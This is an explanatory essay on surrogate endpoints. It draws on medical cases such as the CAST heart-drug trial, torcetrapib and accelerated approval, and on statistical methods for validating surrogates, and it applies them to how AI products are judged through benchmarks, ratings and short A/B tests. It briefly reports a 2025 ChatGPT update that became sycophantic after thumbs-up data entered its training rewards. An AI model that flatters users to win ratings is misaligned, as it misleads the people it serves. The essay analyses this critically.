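# Surrogate Endpoints and Delayed Harms in Evaluating Deployed AI Systems

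## What surrogate endpoints are and how AI products are measured

A surrogate endpoint is an early or inexpensive measurement that researchers use to judge an intervention when the result they care about would take too long or cost too much to observe. The term comes from medicine. Doctors prescribe blood-pressure drugs to prevent strokes, but a trial that measures blood pressure needs fewer patients and less time than one that counts strokes. Many trials have shown that lowering systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) lowers the risk of stroke, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a fall in pressure as evidence that a new drug works. Between 2010 and 2012, the FDA based 45 percent of its new drug approvals on a surrogate.

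Companies that run AI products also rely on surrogates, though they seldom use the word. A company that changes its chatbot would like to know whether people will be better informed, more capable, or at least still happy with the product in a year. But it has to decide within days or weeks, so it uses test scores, ratings and return visits. Drug researchers have long asked how well early measurements can stand in for later results, but the question is fairly new for AI.

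### Basic terms

The final outcome is the result that people ultimately care about. In medicine, that means how a patient "feels, functions or survives", the wording used in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012). A stroke fits this description, but a blood-pressure reading does not, since hardly anyone can feel a change of a few points. For an AI tutor, the final outcome might be whether a pupil can still solve equations next year without help, and the score on today's exercises would be a surrogate for it.

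A treatment effect is the average difference an intervention makes, compared with what would have happened without it. If 70 percent of pupils pass an exam after using the tutor, and 65 percent of those same pupils would have passed anyway, the effect is five percentage points. Nobody can observe the 65 percent directly, because the same pupils cannot both have the tutor and go without it. Randomisation gets round this by using chance to decide which pupils get the tutor. The two groups are then alike on average, in unrecorded traits as well as recorded ones. Researchers can therefore attribute a later difference between the groups to the treatment, apart from chance variation, which is why *Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper on the difficulty of finding surrogates, treats such comparisons as causal.

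An A/B test is a randomised experiment on a live product. For example, one chatbot user in a hundred might get a new version for two weeks while the rest keep the old one. An offline evaluation tests the new version without users. The developer might run it on 500 stored customer questions and have a grader mark the answers. Retention is the share of users who keep coming back, such as the fraction of March sign-ups who still open the app in April. Companies often track it through daily active users, the number of people who use the product on a given day.

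### Why correlation is not enough

A surrogate can correlate with the final outcome even if improving the surrogate does not improve the outcome. Cancer patients whose tumours shrink during treatment live longer than patients whose tumours do not, and many researchers have concluded that a drug that shrinks more tumours will lengthen lives. Fleming and Powers point out that the correlation has two possible explanations. The shrinkage may have lengthened the patients' lives, or the tumours may have shrunk in patients who were sturdier to begin with and would have lived longer on any drug. In the second case, a better shrinkage rate need not help anyone.

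Their example from HIV is clearer. Pregnant women with HIV who have high counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, are less likely to infect their babies. But a drug that raised the count late in pregnancy without reducing the virus would not protect the baby, because the amount of virus in the mother's body affects both the count and the risk of infection.

Online products have the same problem. People who use an app a lot this week also tend to be using it months later, partly because they have more free time, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), an account of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. A burst of notifications can make everybody open the app this week, but it doesn't give them more free time, so it may not increase use months later.

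For a surrogate to be valid, an intervention's effect on the surrogate must predict its effect on the final outcome, which is a stricter condition than correlation. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) showed that even a perfect correlation does not guarantee this. In a hypothetical example, a blood marker exactly predicts the risk of a heart attack. The risk in percent equals the marker in untreated patients and twice the marker in treated patients. If treatment lowers the average marker from 10 to 8, the marker improves but the average risk rises from 10 percent to 16 percent. The treatment has changed the relation between marker and risk, and a correlation computed within either group does not reveal that change.

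Such a change in the relation might occur with adenomas, small growths in the bowel that Baker and Kramer discuss. Some adenomas can turn into cancer, and others are harmless. A drug that prevented only the harmless ones would reduce the number of growths but not the number of cancers.

Some breast cancer patients receive drugs before surgery. If the pathologist then finds no cancer left in the tissue, the result is called a pathological complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses a pooled analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response had less than half the hazard of a later event such as relapse or death (a hazard ratio of 0.44), so the response is very good news for an individual patient. Across trials, however, a treatment's effect on the rate of complete responses accounted for about 3 percent of the variation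 in its effect on survival without such an event. With only 12 trials this estimate is uncertain, but even 25 percent, the top of its confidence interval, would be a poor basis for approving a drug.

Surrogates can also work well. For drugs given after surgery in HER2-positive breast cancer, Buyse and colleagues found that a treatment's effect on survival without relapse accounted for 85 percent of the variation in its effect on overall survival. This surrogate is very useful because it gives results years earlier. About 6 years pass before a fifth of patients have relapsed or died, and about 13 before a fifth have died. Statisticians have developed formal criteria for telling reliable surrogates from unreliable ones.

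The same distinction applies when AI developers check an automated grader against human graders. Close agreement is evidence that the automated grader can distinguish good answers from bad ones. It does not show whether a change that raises the grade will help users, as Schultzberg (2026) argues in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*

### What developers measure, and who sees it

The usual measures for a deployed AI system differ mainly in how long they take to produce results. The table lists them roughly from quickest to slowest.

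| Measure | When it arrives | Who observes it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark or judge score | Minutes to days, before release | The developer |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Seconds after an answer | Users who choose to click; the company keeps the tally |
| Side-by-side preference | Same sitting | A user or paid rater who compares two answers |
| Session length | End of the visit | The company, from its logs |
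| Return within days | One day to two weeks | The company, from its logs |
| Renewal | A month to a year | The company, from its billing records |
| Skill, health or well-being | Months to years | Teachers, doctors, users themselves, and researchers who follow them up |

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, describes three kinds of grader. Code can check an answer, for example by running a program against its tests. A language model can mark an answer against written criteria. Human experts give the most trusted marks but are slow and expensive. A team can repeat automated grading after every change without a bad version harming anyone. The guide also warns that automated grading can create false confidence when the tasks do not resemble what people do with the product.

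Schultzberg's running example, a customer-support chatbot, shows how much the measures at the top of the table can differ from those in the middle. A judge reads a sample of replies and decides whether each one resolves the customer's problem correctly and within company policy. The online outcome is whether the problem was in fact resolved, with no hand-off to a human and no renewed contact within seven days. The judge can finish in an afternoon, while the online outcome takes a week to measure and depends on what the customer does after closing the chat.

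User ratings arrive almost as fast as judge scores and come from actual users, though only some of them. Anthropic calls such feedback sparse and self-selected, and it overrepresents severe problems because most people do not bother to click. Session length and return visits cover everyone who uses the product, but they are harder to interpret, because a long session may mean that the user was absorbed or that the chatbot kept making mistakes.

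OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company combined these measures before releasing a new version of ChatGPT. It first ran offline evaluations, which it describes as a proxy for usefulness. Experts tried the model by hand, and other staff checked it for safety. The company then ran a small A/B test and judged the results by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. None of these measures is from the bottom row of the table.

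The platforms that Sigerson and colleagues brought together typically run tests of this kind for between three days and three months, and an earlier survey of 13 organisations that they cite found that most experiments lasted two weeks or less. Tests this short are worst at measuring retention. On social media, a change in how a platform ranks posts takes around a month to reach half of its long-run effect on daily active users. If subscriptions renew every 30 days, a two-week test ends before many subscribers have to decide whether to renew.

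Each row of the table can serve as a surrogate for a row further down, so errors can accumulate. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) examined one early link in this chain by having a language model stand in for human readers in past headline experiments from Upworthy. The model's raw responses recovered 39 percent of the headlines' effect on people. Statistical calibration closed the gap, but it required human data. A click on a headline is itself only a quickly measured surrogate for what the reader gets from the article.

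Unlike the other rows, the bottom row lists outcomes that a company's logs don't record, such as whether a user passed an exam, slept better or lost touch with friends. Measuring these outcomes requires a survey, an examination or a trial that follows people for months.

### Five ways a short-term measure can mislead

Even a perfectly accurate measurement can mislead about the final outcome in at least five ways, and several of them may apply to a single product change.

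An intervention may cause harm in a way that the measure does not capture. Hormone therapy after the menopause lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol have less heart disease, so doctors long expected the therapy to protect the heart. A randomised trial found that it increased cardiac events. Baker and Kramer suggest that it made the blood in the coronary arteries more prone to clot, which a cholesterol test would not detect. Two drugs that calmed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack tripled the death rate. A chatbot that writes a student's essays could similarly get excellent ratings while the student learns nothing.

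A surrogate can mislead when a treatment changes it in one group of people but the outcome depends on it in another. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises work by the statistician Tyler VanderWeele, who recommends checking for this. A warmer chatbot might get more thumbs-up from contented users while a few isolated users, who never rate it, come to rely on it too much. Short experiments also over-represent heavy users and can miss anyone who doesn't use the product during the test.

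A measure can also become less informative once people try to raise it. A participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave the example of a platform where activity at day 7 had predicted activity at day 60. If a team starts sending a notification every seven days, day-7 activity will rise but will no longer predict day-60 activity in the same way. AI developers can raise a measure more directly, because they train models on the same signals they use to judge them. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training rewards for an April 2025 ChatGPT update, and the measures it looked at in the A/B test included the same kind of clicks.

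Effects may build up or fade after the test ends. At Pinterest, a badge feature first raised daily active users by 7 percent, but the gain later shrank to 2.5 percent. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing how many adverts listeners heard could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Most participants in the workshop thought that reversals, where a change helps early and hurts later or the other way round, are rare, and that they are overrepresented in published work because they make better stories. Their view carries weight because they have run a great many experiments, although they agreed that systematic public data are scarce. They had in mind long-run business results such as retention and revenue, so their experience is much weaker evidence about learning or health.

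Finally, an average can hide a rare harm. If a change makes 99 users in 100 better off by one point and the other worse off by 50, the average still rises by about half a point. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) gives a formal version of this problem, in which a treatment harms some individuals even though it never worsens anyone's surrogate, a better surrogate never worsens anyone's outcome, and the average outcome does not get worse. Rare harms matter for AI products because so many people can use them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a harm to one user in ten thousand would have reached 50,000 people. An A/B test that gave the new version to 20,000 users would have included, on average, two of the people harmed.

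## Heart drugs that improved the surrogate and raised mortality

Even a common harm can go unnoticed. In the late 1980s, American doctors were prescribing two drugs, encainide and flecainide, to heart patients with irregular heartbeats. The drugs steadied the heartbeat, which was the surrogate, but they also caused about one extra death for every 22 heart attack survivors who took them for ten months. Doctors did not know this until a trial compared the drugs with a placebo.

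### Why doctors suppressed extra beats

A heart attack scars the muscle, and a scarred heart often produces extra beats, in which the main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, a philosophical paper on the case, explains that an extra beat can turn into ventricular fibrillation. In fibrillation the heart quivers instead of pumping, and the patient dies within minutes unless someone restarts it. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that patients with more of these extra beats died at four times the rate of others. A drug that removed the extra beats should therefore have prevented sudden deaths.

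Flecainide came to market in 1986 and encainide in 1987. The FDA had approved them for life-threatening rhythm disturbances and for milder ones that caused symptoms, provided the doctor thought the benefit worth the risk. Many doctors also prescribed them to patients without symptoms. In *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989), the cardiologist James Maloney reported the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs in April 1989. He added that advertisements in medical journals had played down the drugs' known tendency to cause rhythm disturbances.

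Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* describes how a 1983 review of trials had already found no evidence that these drugs reduced deaths. Some trials that suggested the drugs were lethal had never been reported, for commercial reasons. But encainide and flecainide suppressed extra beats better than the older drugs, and patients tolerated them better, so it was easy to hope that they would reduce deaths where the others had not.

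### The trial

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a pilot study of 500 patients in 1982, which confirmed that the drugs suppressed extra beats and found no major toxicity. The institute then launched the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which enrolled its first patients in June 1987. These patients had survived a heart attack and had a weakened heart, at least six extra beats an hour, and mild symptoms or none. The institute planned to randomise 4,400 such patients and follow them for three years.

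CAST began with an unblinded run-in phase, in which every patient took one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) until doctors found one that cut the extra beats by at least 80 percent. Patients whose rhythm got worse, or who could not tolerate the drugs, did not continue. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 people had entered the run-in and 1,727 had passed it. Investigators then randomly assigned each of these patients to stay on the drug that had worked or switch to a matching placebo.

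The run-in gave the surrogate the best possible chance, because everyone in the comparison had already responded to the drug as intended. If the trial had included people whose extra beats persisted, defenders of the surrogate could have blamed a bad result on them. The run-in also favoured the drugs, because people who had reacted badly straight away were no longer included.

The CAST investigators had planned a one-sided statistical test, which tests for benefit but not for harm. The trial's monitoring board was a group of outside experts who would examine results while the trial was running. Before enrolment began, the board asked for a stricter test of benefit and added a matching threshold for harm. DeMets and Friedman write that its members did not expect to need the harm threshold.

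In September 1988 the board saw its first results, with the groups labelled only X and Y. There had been 19 sudden deaths among the 571 patients on the drugs and 3 among the 576 in the other group. The members thought 22 deaths too few to act on and chose not to learn which group was which. Some clinics had been slow to report deaths, and the late reports would have raised the counts to 22 on the drugs and 10 in the other group. By late January the gap had widened. In March the board learned which group was on the drugs, asked staff to check that nobody had mixed up the treatment labels, and had the clinics searched for unreported deaths. In mid-April it recommended stopping encainide and flecainide, when about 15 percent of the deaths that the trial had been designed to collect had occurred.

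The table shows the first published count, from the CAST investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989), and the final 1991 count, which DeMets and Friedman reproduce.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| **1989 report:** patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Arrhythmic deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| **1991 report:** patients | 755 | 743 |
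| Deaths and resuscitated cardiac arrests, any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Those due to arrhythmia | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) |

The final totals include eight people whom doctors resuscitated, seven of them on the drugs. Excluding those eight, 56 people died in the drug group and 25 in the comparison group. In the 1989 data, the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The trial was designed to detect a 30 percent reduction in sudden death.

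Apart from deaths and cardiac arrests, the drug and placebo groups looked alike in the 1991 results, with similar numbers of new heart attacks, fainting fits, non-fatal rhythm disturbances and cases of heart failure. Someone who watched only for complaints and minor side effects would have seen nothing wrong. The excess extended beyond deaths from rhythm disturbances. Eleven patients on the drugs died or had a cardiac arrest in shock after a new heart attack, compared with 3 on placebo. The investigators could not explain how the drugs had done this.

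The trial continued with moricizine alone, and this time investigators also randomly assigned patients to the drug or placebo during a two-week run-in. In those two weeks, 17 patients died suddenly on moricizine and 3 on placebo. There was no clear difference between the groups among patients who went on to the main phase. A trial that counted deaths only after the run-in, as the first part of CAST had done, would have missed nearly all of the harm. The board ended this part too, in July 1991.

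### What doctors would have believed without the trial

No cardiologist could have detected this harm from their own patients alone. The trial's designers had expected about 11 percent of such patients to die suddenly within three years, or roughly 3 percent in ten months. On the drugs, 4.5 percent died of an arrhythmia or had a cardiac arrest within ten months. A doctor with 20 of these patients would have seen about one such event, hardly more than expected in people with damaged hearts, and the other 19 patients' heart tracings would have looked better than before. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, found the result especially surprising because the patients' risk of arrhythmic death had been only moderate.

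National death statistics would not have helped much. The number of people the drugs killed outside the trial is disputed. *Testing Treatments* repeats an estimate that rhythm drugs of this kind caused tens of thousands of deaths a year in the United States. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, checked such claims against the death rate from coronary disease. The rate fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990, without rising as sales of the drugs grew or falling faster when sales dropped by 75 percent after CAST. They concluded that the data ruled out an excess of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year.

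A rough calculation suggests why the two sides disagree so much. If all 200,000 users had faced the excess risk seen in CAST, about 11,000 would have died each year. But many of them had other rhythm disorders and had never had a heart attack, so the true figure was probably much lower. Reaching a larger estimate requires assuming more patients or including deaths from older drugs that CAST did not test. Coronary deaths were falling throughout this period, so the national figures gave no reason to suspect the drugs.

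The 2026 review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the warning about the drug for people with a previous heart attack and a weak heart, but objects that doctors extended it to many other kinds of heart disease without direct evidence.

### Other treatments with misleading early results

Torcetrapib raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, which tends to be higher in people with less heart disease. Its maker, Pfizer, tested it in high-risk patients who were all also taking a statin. *Effects of torcetrapib in patients at high risk for coronary events* reports that after a year, HDL had risen by 72.1 percent and LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, had fallen by 24.9 percent. Despite these large improvements, the hazard of a major cardiovascular event was 25 percent higher with torcetrapib than without it, and the hazard of death was 58 percent higher.

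Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006 on the advice of its monitoring board, when 82 patients on torcetrapib and 51 in the comparison group had died. Mail & Guardian's *Pfizer withdraws heart drug* (2006) reported that the company had planned to apply for a licence the following year. Follow-up was supposed to average four and a half years, but the median was 550 days when the trial stopped, according to NEJM Clinician.

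In this case a second surrogate, blood pressure, had worsened. Torcetrapib raised systolic pressure by 5.4 points, and smaller trials had already shown an increase. It also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) gave two possible explanations for the harm: a side effect unrelated to cholesterol, or HDL that was abundant but did not work normally. The trial could not show which was right. If a side effect was to blame, raising HDL might still be worthwhile with a drug that lacked it. If the HDL did not work normally, the cholesterol test had been counting particles that did no good.

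The cancer drug bevacizumab was a less dramatic failure, in that it delayed tumour growth but was not shown to lengthen survival in breast cancer. It hinders the growth of the blood vessels that feed a tumour. In 2008 the FDA approved it for advanced breast cancer on the basis of progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies. In the main trial, E2100, median progression-free survival was 11.8 months for women who took bevacizumab with the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel and 5.9 months for those on paclitaxel alone. Median overall survival was 26.7 months against 25.2, a difference that chance could easily explain. Two later trials found a shorter delay in tumour growth, of between one and three months, and also found no improvement in survival. The FDA withdrew the breast cancer approval in 2011.

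Supporters of progression-free survival fairly point out that patients move on to other drugs once a tumour grows, and those drugs can hide a real difference in overall survival. But this does not happen in every disease, so the surrogate has to be checked for each one. Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) notes that progression-free survival predicts overall survival very well in advanced colorectal cancer.

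Early results can also make a treatment look worse than it is. A trial of tight blood-sugar control followed 1,441 people with diabetes for an average of six years. DeMets recounts in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes* that tiny bulges in the vessels of the retina, a surrogate for loss of sight, at first looked worse under tight control. With longer follow-up, the same treatment clearly reduced visual impairment. If the investigators had stopped at the early measurement, they would have rejected a treatment that protects people's eyes.

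### Approving first and confirming later

Regulators kept using surrogates after CAST. In 1992, at the height of the HIV epidemic, the FDA created a pathway called accelerated approval for serious conditions without good treatments. It lets a company sell a drug that improves a surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, but the company must then run a confirmatory trial that measures the benefit itself. The FDA grants regular approval if the trial succeeds and can withdraw the drug if it fails. The Institute for Progress traces the idea to Robert Temple, an FDA official who in the 1980s separated such surrogates from validated ones like blood pressure. A software company that releases a change after a good two-week test is usually relying on a surrogate too, but nobody requires it to measure the benefit itself afterward.

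Confirming the benefit after approval has been the weak part in medicine too. In a 2024 JAMA paper, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed up 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them, or 43 percent. The FDA had nevertheless given regular approval to 29, in some cases based on another surrogate. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials, and trials for 35 of those approvals were past their planned completion dates.

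A company already selling a drug has little reason to hurry to finish a study that might end those sales. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* gives the example of eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy that the FDA approved in 2016 because it slightly raised the level of a muscle protein. The agency approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate, and when the memo was written, no completed study had confirmed a benefit from any of them.

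A confirmatory trial is a limited safeguard if the surrogate had little support to begin with, as was the case for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The FDA approved it in 2021 because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, although clearing amyloid had not reliably slowed mental decline in several large trials. None of the 11 members of the advisory committee had recommended approval, and three resigned. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage of the drug, which was priced at $56,000 a year, and it later left the market.

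Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug, companies must report on the trial's progress every six months, and the agency can withdraw approval through a faster procedure. Some evidence supports the first change, since drugs whose confirmatory trials had begun before approval reached either regular approval or withdrawal sooner.

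The new law does less about the quality of the surrogates. The FDA publishes a list of more than 200 that it has accepted or would accept, without grading the evidence for any of them. The Federation of American Scientists cites a review of 15 validation studies of cancer surrogates by the FDA. Only one of the studies found a strong correlation with overall survival. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the review found no published pooled analysis of whether treatments that improve the surrogate also help patients.

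How long a surrogate endpoint has been in use seems to affect its acceptance more than the evidence for it does. Duke Clinical Research Institute's *From Survival to Significance* describes an October 2025 expert meeting where participants compared progression-free survival, a cancer measure, with the rate at which kidney function declines. Progression-free survival is widely used despite its weak links to overall survival. The FDA has accepted the rate of kidney function decline only in some settings, although it has a very strong and consistent link to later kidney failure.

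### Where the early measure was right

The main case for surrogates comes from HIV. Viral load is the amount of the virus in a patient's blood, and a drug can lower it within weeks. The FDA approved indinavir, one of the first protease inhibitors, in March 1996 because it lowered viral load and raised the count of CD4 immune cells. About a year later, the ACTG 320 trial of 1,156 patients confirmed the benefit. Among patients who added indinavir to two older drugs, 6 percent developed AIDS or died, compared with 11 percent of those who took only the older drugs. Deaths from HIV in the United States fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997, largely because of such combinations, so delaying approval by a year would have led to many more deaths.

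The FDA later accepted viral load for regular approval also. As treatment improved, so few trial participants died that a study designed to count deaths would have taken years. Viral load had an advantage over extra heartbeats as a surrogate because the virus causes the disease, while the extra beats may have been mostly a sign of a damaged heart.

Not every HIV measurement predicted outcomes as well. DeMets describes a comparison of two early drugs, ddI and ddC, in 467 patients. After two months the CD4 count favoured ddI by 20 cells, but 100 patients on ddI died, compared with 88 on ddC. The difference in deaths could have been due to chance (p = 0.07), but it did not favour ddI.

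Speed also affects which drugs companies try to develop. The Institute for Progress cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that the FDA had used surrogates for 92 percent of approvals in blood cancers and 53 percent in solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research money, and the study attributed the difference to shorter trials. Without surrogates, preventive drugs might not be tested in trials at all, because waiting for healthy people to fall ill can take decades. These are good arguments for using surrogates that work, but they don't help anyone decide whether a particular surrogate works.

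Bone density shows how much work that decision can take. In a trial of 202 women with osteoporosis, DeMets reports, fluoride raised spinal bone density by 35 percent, but the women who took it had 72 fractures outside the spine, against 24 in the comparison group. That trial alone was evidence against using bone density as a surrogate, but researchers who pooled trials of many osteoporosis treatments found enough evidence that gains in density predict fewer fractures. In December 2025 the FDA qualified bone density for use in future osteoporosis trials. The researchers had started the project in 2013 and needed no new patients, because decades of trials had already recorded both density and fractures.

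## How statisticians test whether a surrogate can be trusted

The osteoporosis researchers needed decades of old trials because a single trial provides little evidence about a surrogate. It yields one effect on bone density and one on fractures, and nobody can tell from that pair of numbers whether a larger gain in density would have prevented more fractures. Since 1989 statisticians have still tried to test surrogates with one trial by comparing the patients within it. They ran into difficulties, which is why the recommended approach is now to pool many trials.

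In the formulas below, Z is 1 for people who get the treatment and 0 for people who do not, S is the surrogate, and Y is the final outcome. Higher values of S and Y are better.

### The surrogate paradox

Suppose a study app starts sending reminders to open it every day. S is 1 for students who open it daily and 0 for the rest. Y is the number of points daily use adds to a student's exam result months later. Keen students, who make up 40 percent of users, open the app daily with or without reminders and gain 3 points from it. The other 60 percent open it daily only if reminded. When they do, they lose 1 point because they click through the exercises instead of doing their homework.

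| | Share of users | S without reminders | S with reminders | Y without reminders | Y with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen students | 40% | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reluctant students | 60% | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The reminders raise S by 0.6. Daily use raises Y by 0.6 on average, because 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. But the reminders lower the average exam result by 0.6, from 1.2 to 0.6. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. It happens here because the reminders change the habits of only those students whom daily use harms, while the average benefit of daily use comes from keen students, whose habits stay the same.

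The company could not have foreseen the problem from data collected before the reminders. Without reminders, daily users gain 3 points and everyone else gains none, so S and Y correlate perfectly. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, describe a criterion that would exclude the paradox. The effect of treatment on S, multiplied by the average effect of S on Y, must have the same sign as the effect of treatment on Y. The example fails this criterion because the product is +0.36 and the effect of treatment on Y is −0.6. But checking the criterion requires knowing the effect of treatment on Y, and anyone who knows that doesn't need a surrogate.

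### Prentice's conditions

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal definition. A test of whether treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the final outcome. His main condition for this is

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

Prentice's condition is that once we know a person's surrogate, also knowing whether they had the treatment doesn't help us predict their outcome. If blood pressure meets this condition for stroke, two people with the same blood pressure have the same risk of a stroke, even if only one of them reached it by taking a drug. Prentice wrote the condition for survival times, using the risk of an event at each moment, and *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) gives that version.

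Researchers usually check four things in a trial. Treatment must affect S, treatment must affect Y, S must predict Y, and the effect of treatment on Y must vanish once they adjust for S. Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, express the checks as regressions, which in simplified notation are

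S = a₁ + αZ + error

Y = a₂ + βZ + error

Y = a₃ + β_S Z + γS + error

α is the treatment's effect on the surrogate, and β is its effect on the outcome. The remaining effect, β_S, is the difference in outcome between treated and untreated people who have the same surrogate value. Prentice's main condition requires β_S to be zero.

The study app fails this check. Among students who open it daily, those without reminders average 3 points and those with reminders average 0.6, so β_S is −2.4. Reminders affect exam results only through daily use, but the check still fails because keenness affects both use and results, and randomising the reminders does not make daily users similar to other students. The failure is easy to overlook because a diagram with arrows only from reminders to use and from use to results can make daily use look like an ideal surrogate.

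If the condition had held, the paradox could not have occurred. For a yes-or-no surrogate, the effect on Y would then equal the effect on S multiplied by the average Y among people with S = 1 minus the average Y among people with S = 0. If both the effect on S and this difference are positive, the effect on Y is positive too.

To check the conditions, researchers need a trial that measured S and Y in the same people and ran long enough to show an effect on Y. They must also show that the remaining effect is exactly zero, which is harder. A small trial will often miss even a large remaining effect, so poor data can make a surrogate look good. Even if a surrogate clearly met the conditions, the result would apply only to the treatment in the trial. Extra heartbeats could have met them in a trial of a safe drug that suppressed them, but that result would have given no information about the drugs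 in CAST. Buyse and colleagues judge that the conditions remain important as a concept but have not led to convincing claims that a surrogate is valid.

### The proportion of the effect explained

Few surrogates could ever capture the whole effect of a treatment, so in 1992 Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed measuring how much of it they capture:

Proportion explained = 1 − β_S / β

If tutoring raises exam results by 10 points overall, and by 4 points among students with the same score on an early quiz, the quiz explains 60 percent of the effect. This calculation uses the same data as a test of Prentice's conditions.

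Although it is called a proportion, the result can fall below 0 or above 100 percent. For the study app, β is −0.6 and β_S is −2.4, so the proportion explained by daily use is minus 300 percent. The estimate is also very unstable, because it is calculated by dividing by the estimated overall effect, which is uncertain. Suppose a trial estimates an overall effect of 2 points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 3.8. Even if the remaining effect were known to be exactly 1 point, the proportion explained could be anything from minus 400 percent to 74 percent. Newer methods of causal inference can estimate the proportion more carefully, but Buyse and colleagues point out that these methods rely on untestable assumptions.

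### Principal stratification

Both approaches compare treated and untreated people who ended up with the same surrogate value, but the two groups may contain different kinds of people. In the study app, the daily users without reminders are all keen, while most of those with reminders are reluctant. To avoid this problem, Frangakis and Rubin suggested in 2002 sorting people by the surrogate values they would have without treatment, S(0), and with it, S(1).

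For a yes-or-no surrogate this gives four groups, which they called principal strata. Some students would open the app daily with or without reminders, some would not open it daily either way, some would do so only with reminders, and some only without them. Reminders cannot move a student from one group to another, so a comparison within a group is fair.

Frangakis and Rubin required that treatment change the outcome only in people whose surrogate it changes, a condition they called causal necessity. In symbols, the outcomes Y(0) and Y(1) must have the same distribution among people with S(0) = S(1). They also required the surrogate to predict the outcome well in a future study that measures only the surrogate.

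Nobody can observe both S(0) and S(1) for the same person. A student who gets reminders and opens the app daily might have opened it daily without them. Researchers therefore have to make assumptions, for instance that reminders never discourage anyone from opening the app. Margueritte and colleagues show that even infinitely many randomised trials could not reveal how the effect on the surrogate and the effect on the outcome are related in individuals.

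Causal necessity does not exclude the paradox either. The reminders leave daily use unchanged only in keen students, whose exam results also stay the same, so daily use meets the condition. The condition rules out effects that bypass the surrogate, but it does not guarantee that people are better off when their surrogate improves.

### Trial-level surrogacy

Pooling trials avoids the need to know what would have happened to each individual. Researchers estimate two numbers in every trial, the effect on the surrogate (α) and the effect on the final outcome (β). They then fit a line through the results:

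β_i = λ₀ + λ₁α_i + error_i

The subscript i marks the trial, so each trial contributes one point. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 means the surrogate effect predicts the outcome effect exactly, and an R² of 0 means it does not help predict it. Statisticians can use this method without establishing why the two effects are related.

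This approach would have exposed the problem with the study app. Suppose the company had tested ten kinds of reminder, each of which brought a different share of the reluctant students to daily use. Every 0.1 increase in average S would have lowered average Y by 0.1. The points would lie on a line with a slope of −1 and an R² of 1, showing the company that the more daily use a reminder produced, the more it hurt exam results. If some of the reminders had instead brought back keen students who had stopped using the app daily, the points for those tests would lie on a different, upward-sloping line. The R² for the whole set would then fall, so a trial-level result depends on which treatments are pooled.

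The main difficulty in testing a surrogate is getting enough data. Researchers need many randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the final outcome, preferably with individual patients' records. They must also allow for error in each trial's estimated treatment effects. If one trial's treatment group happens to have healthier patients, both the surrogate and the outcome will look better there, so chance alone can make the two estimated effects correlate. Random error can also make a real relationship look weaker. Belin, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, note that the usual regression ignores these errors, while a two-stage method by Burzykowski and Buyse estimates both effects together and corrects for them.

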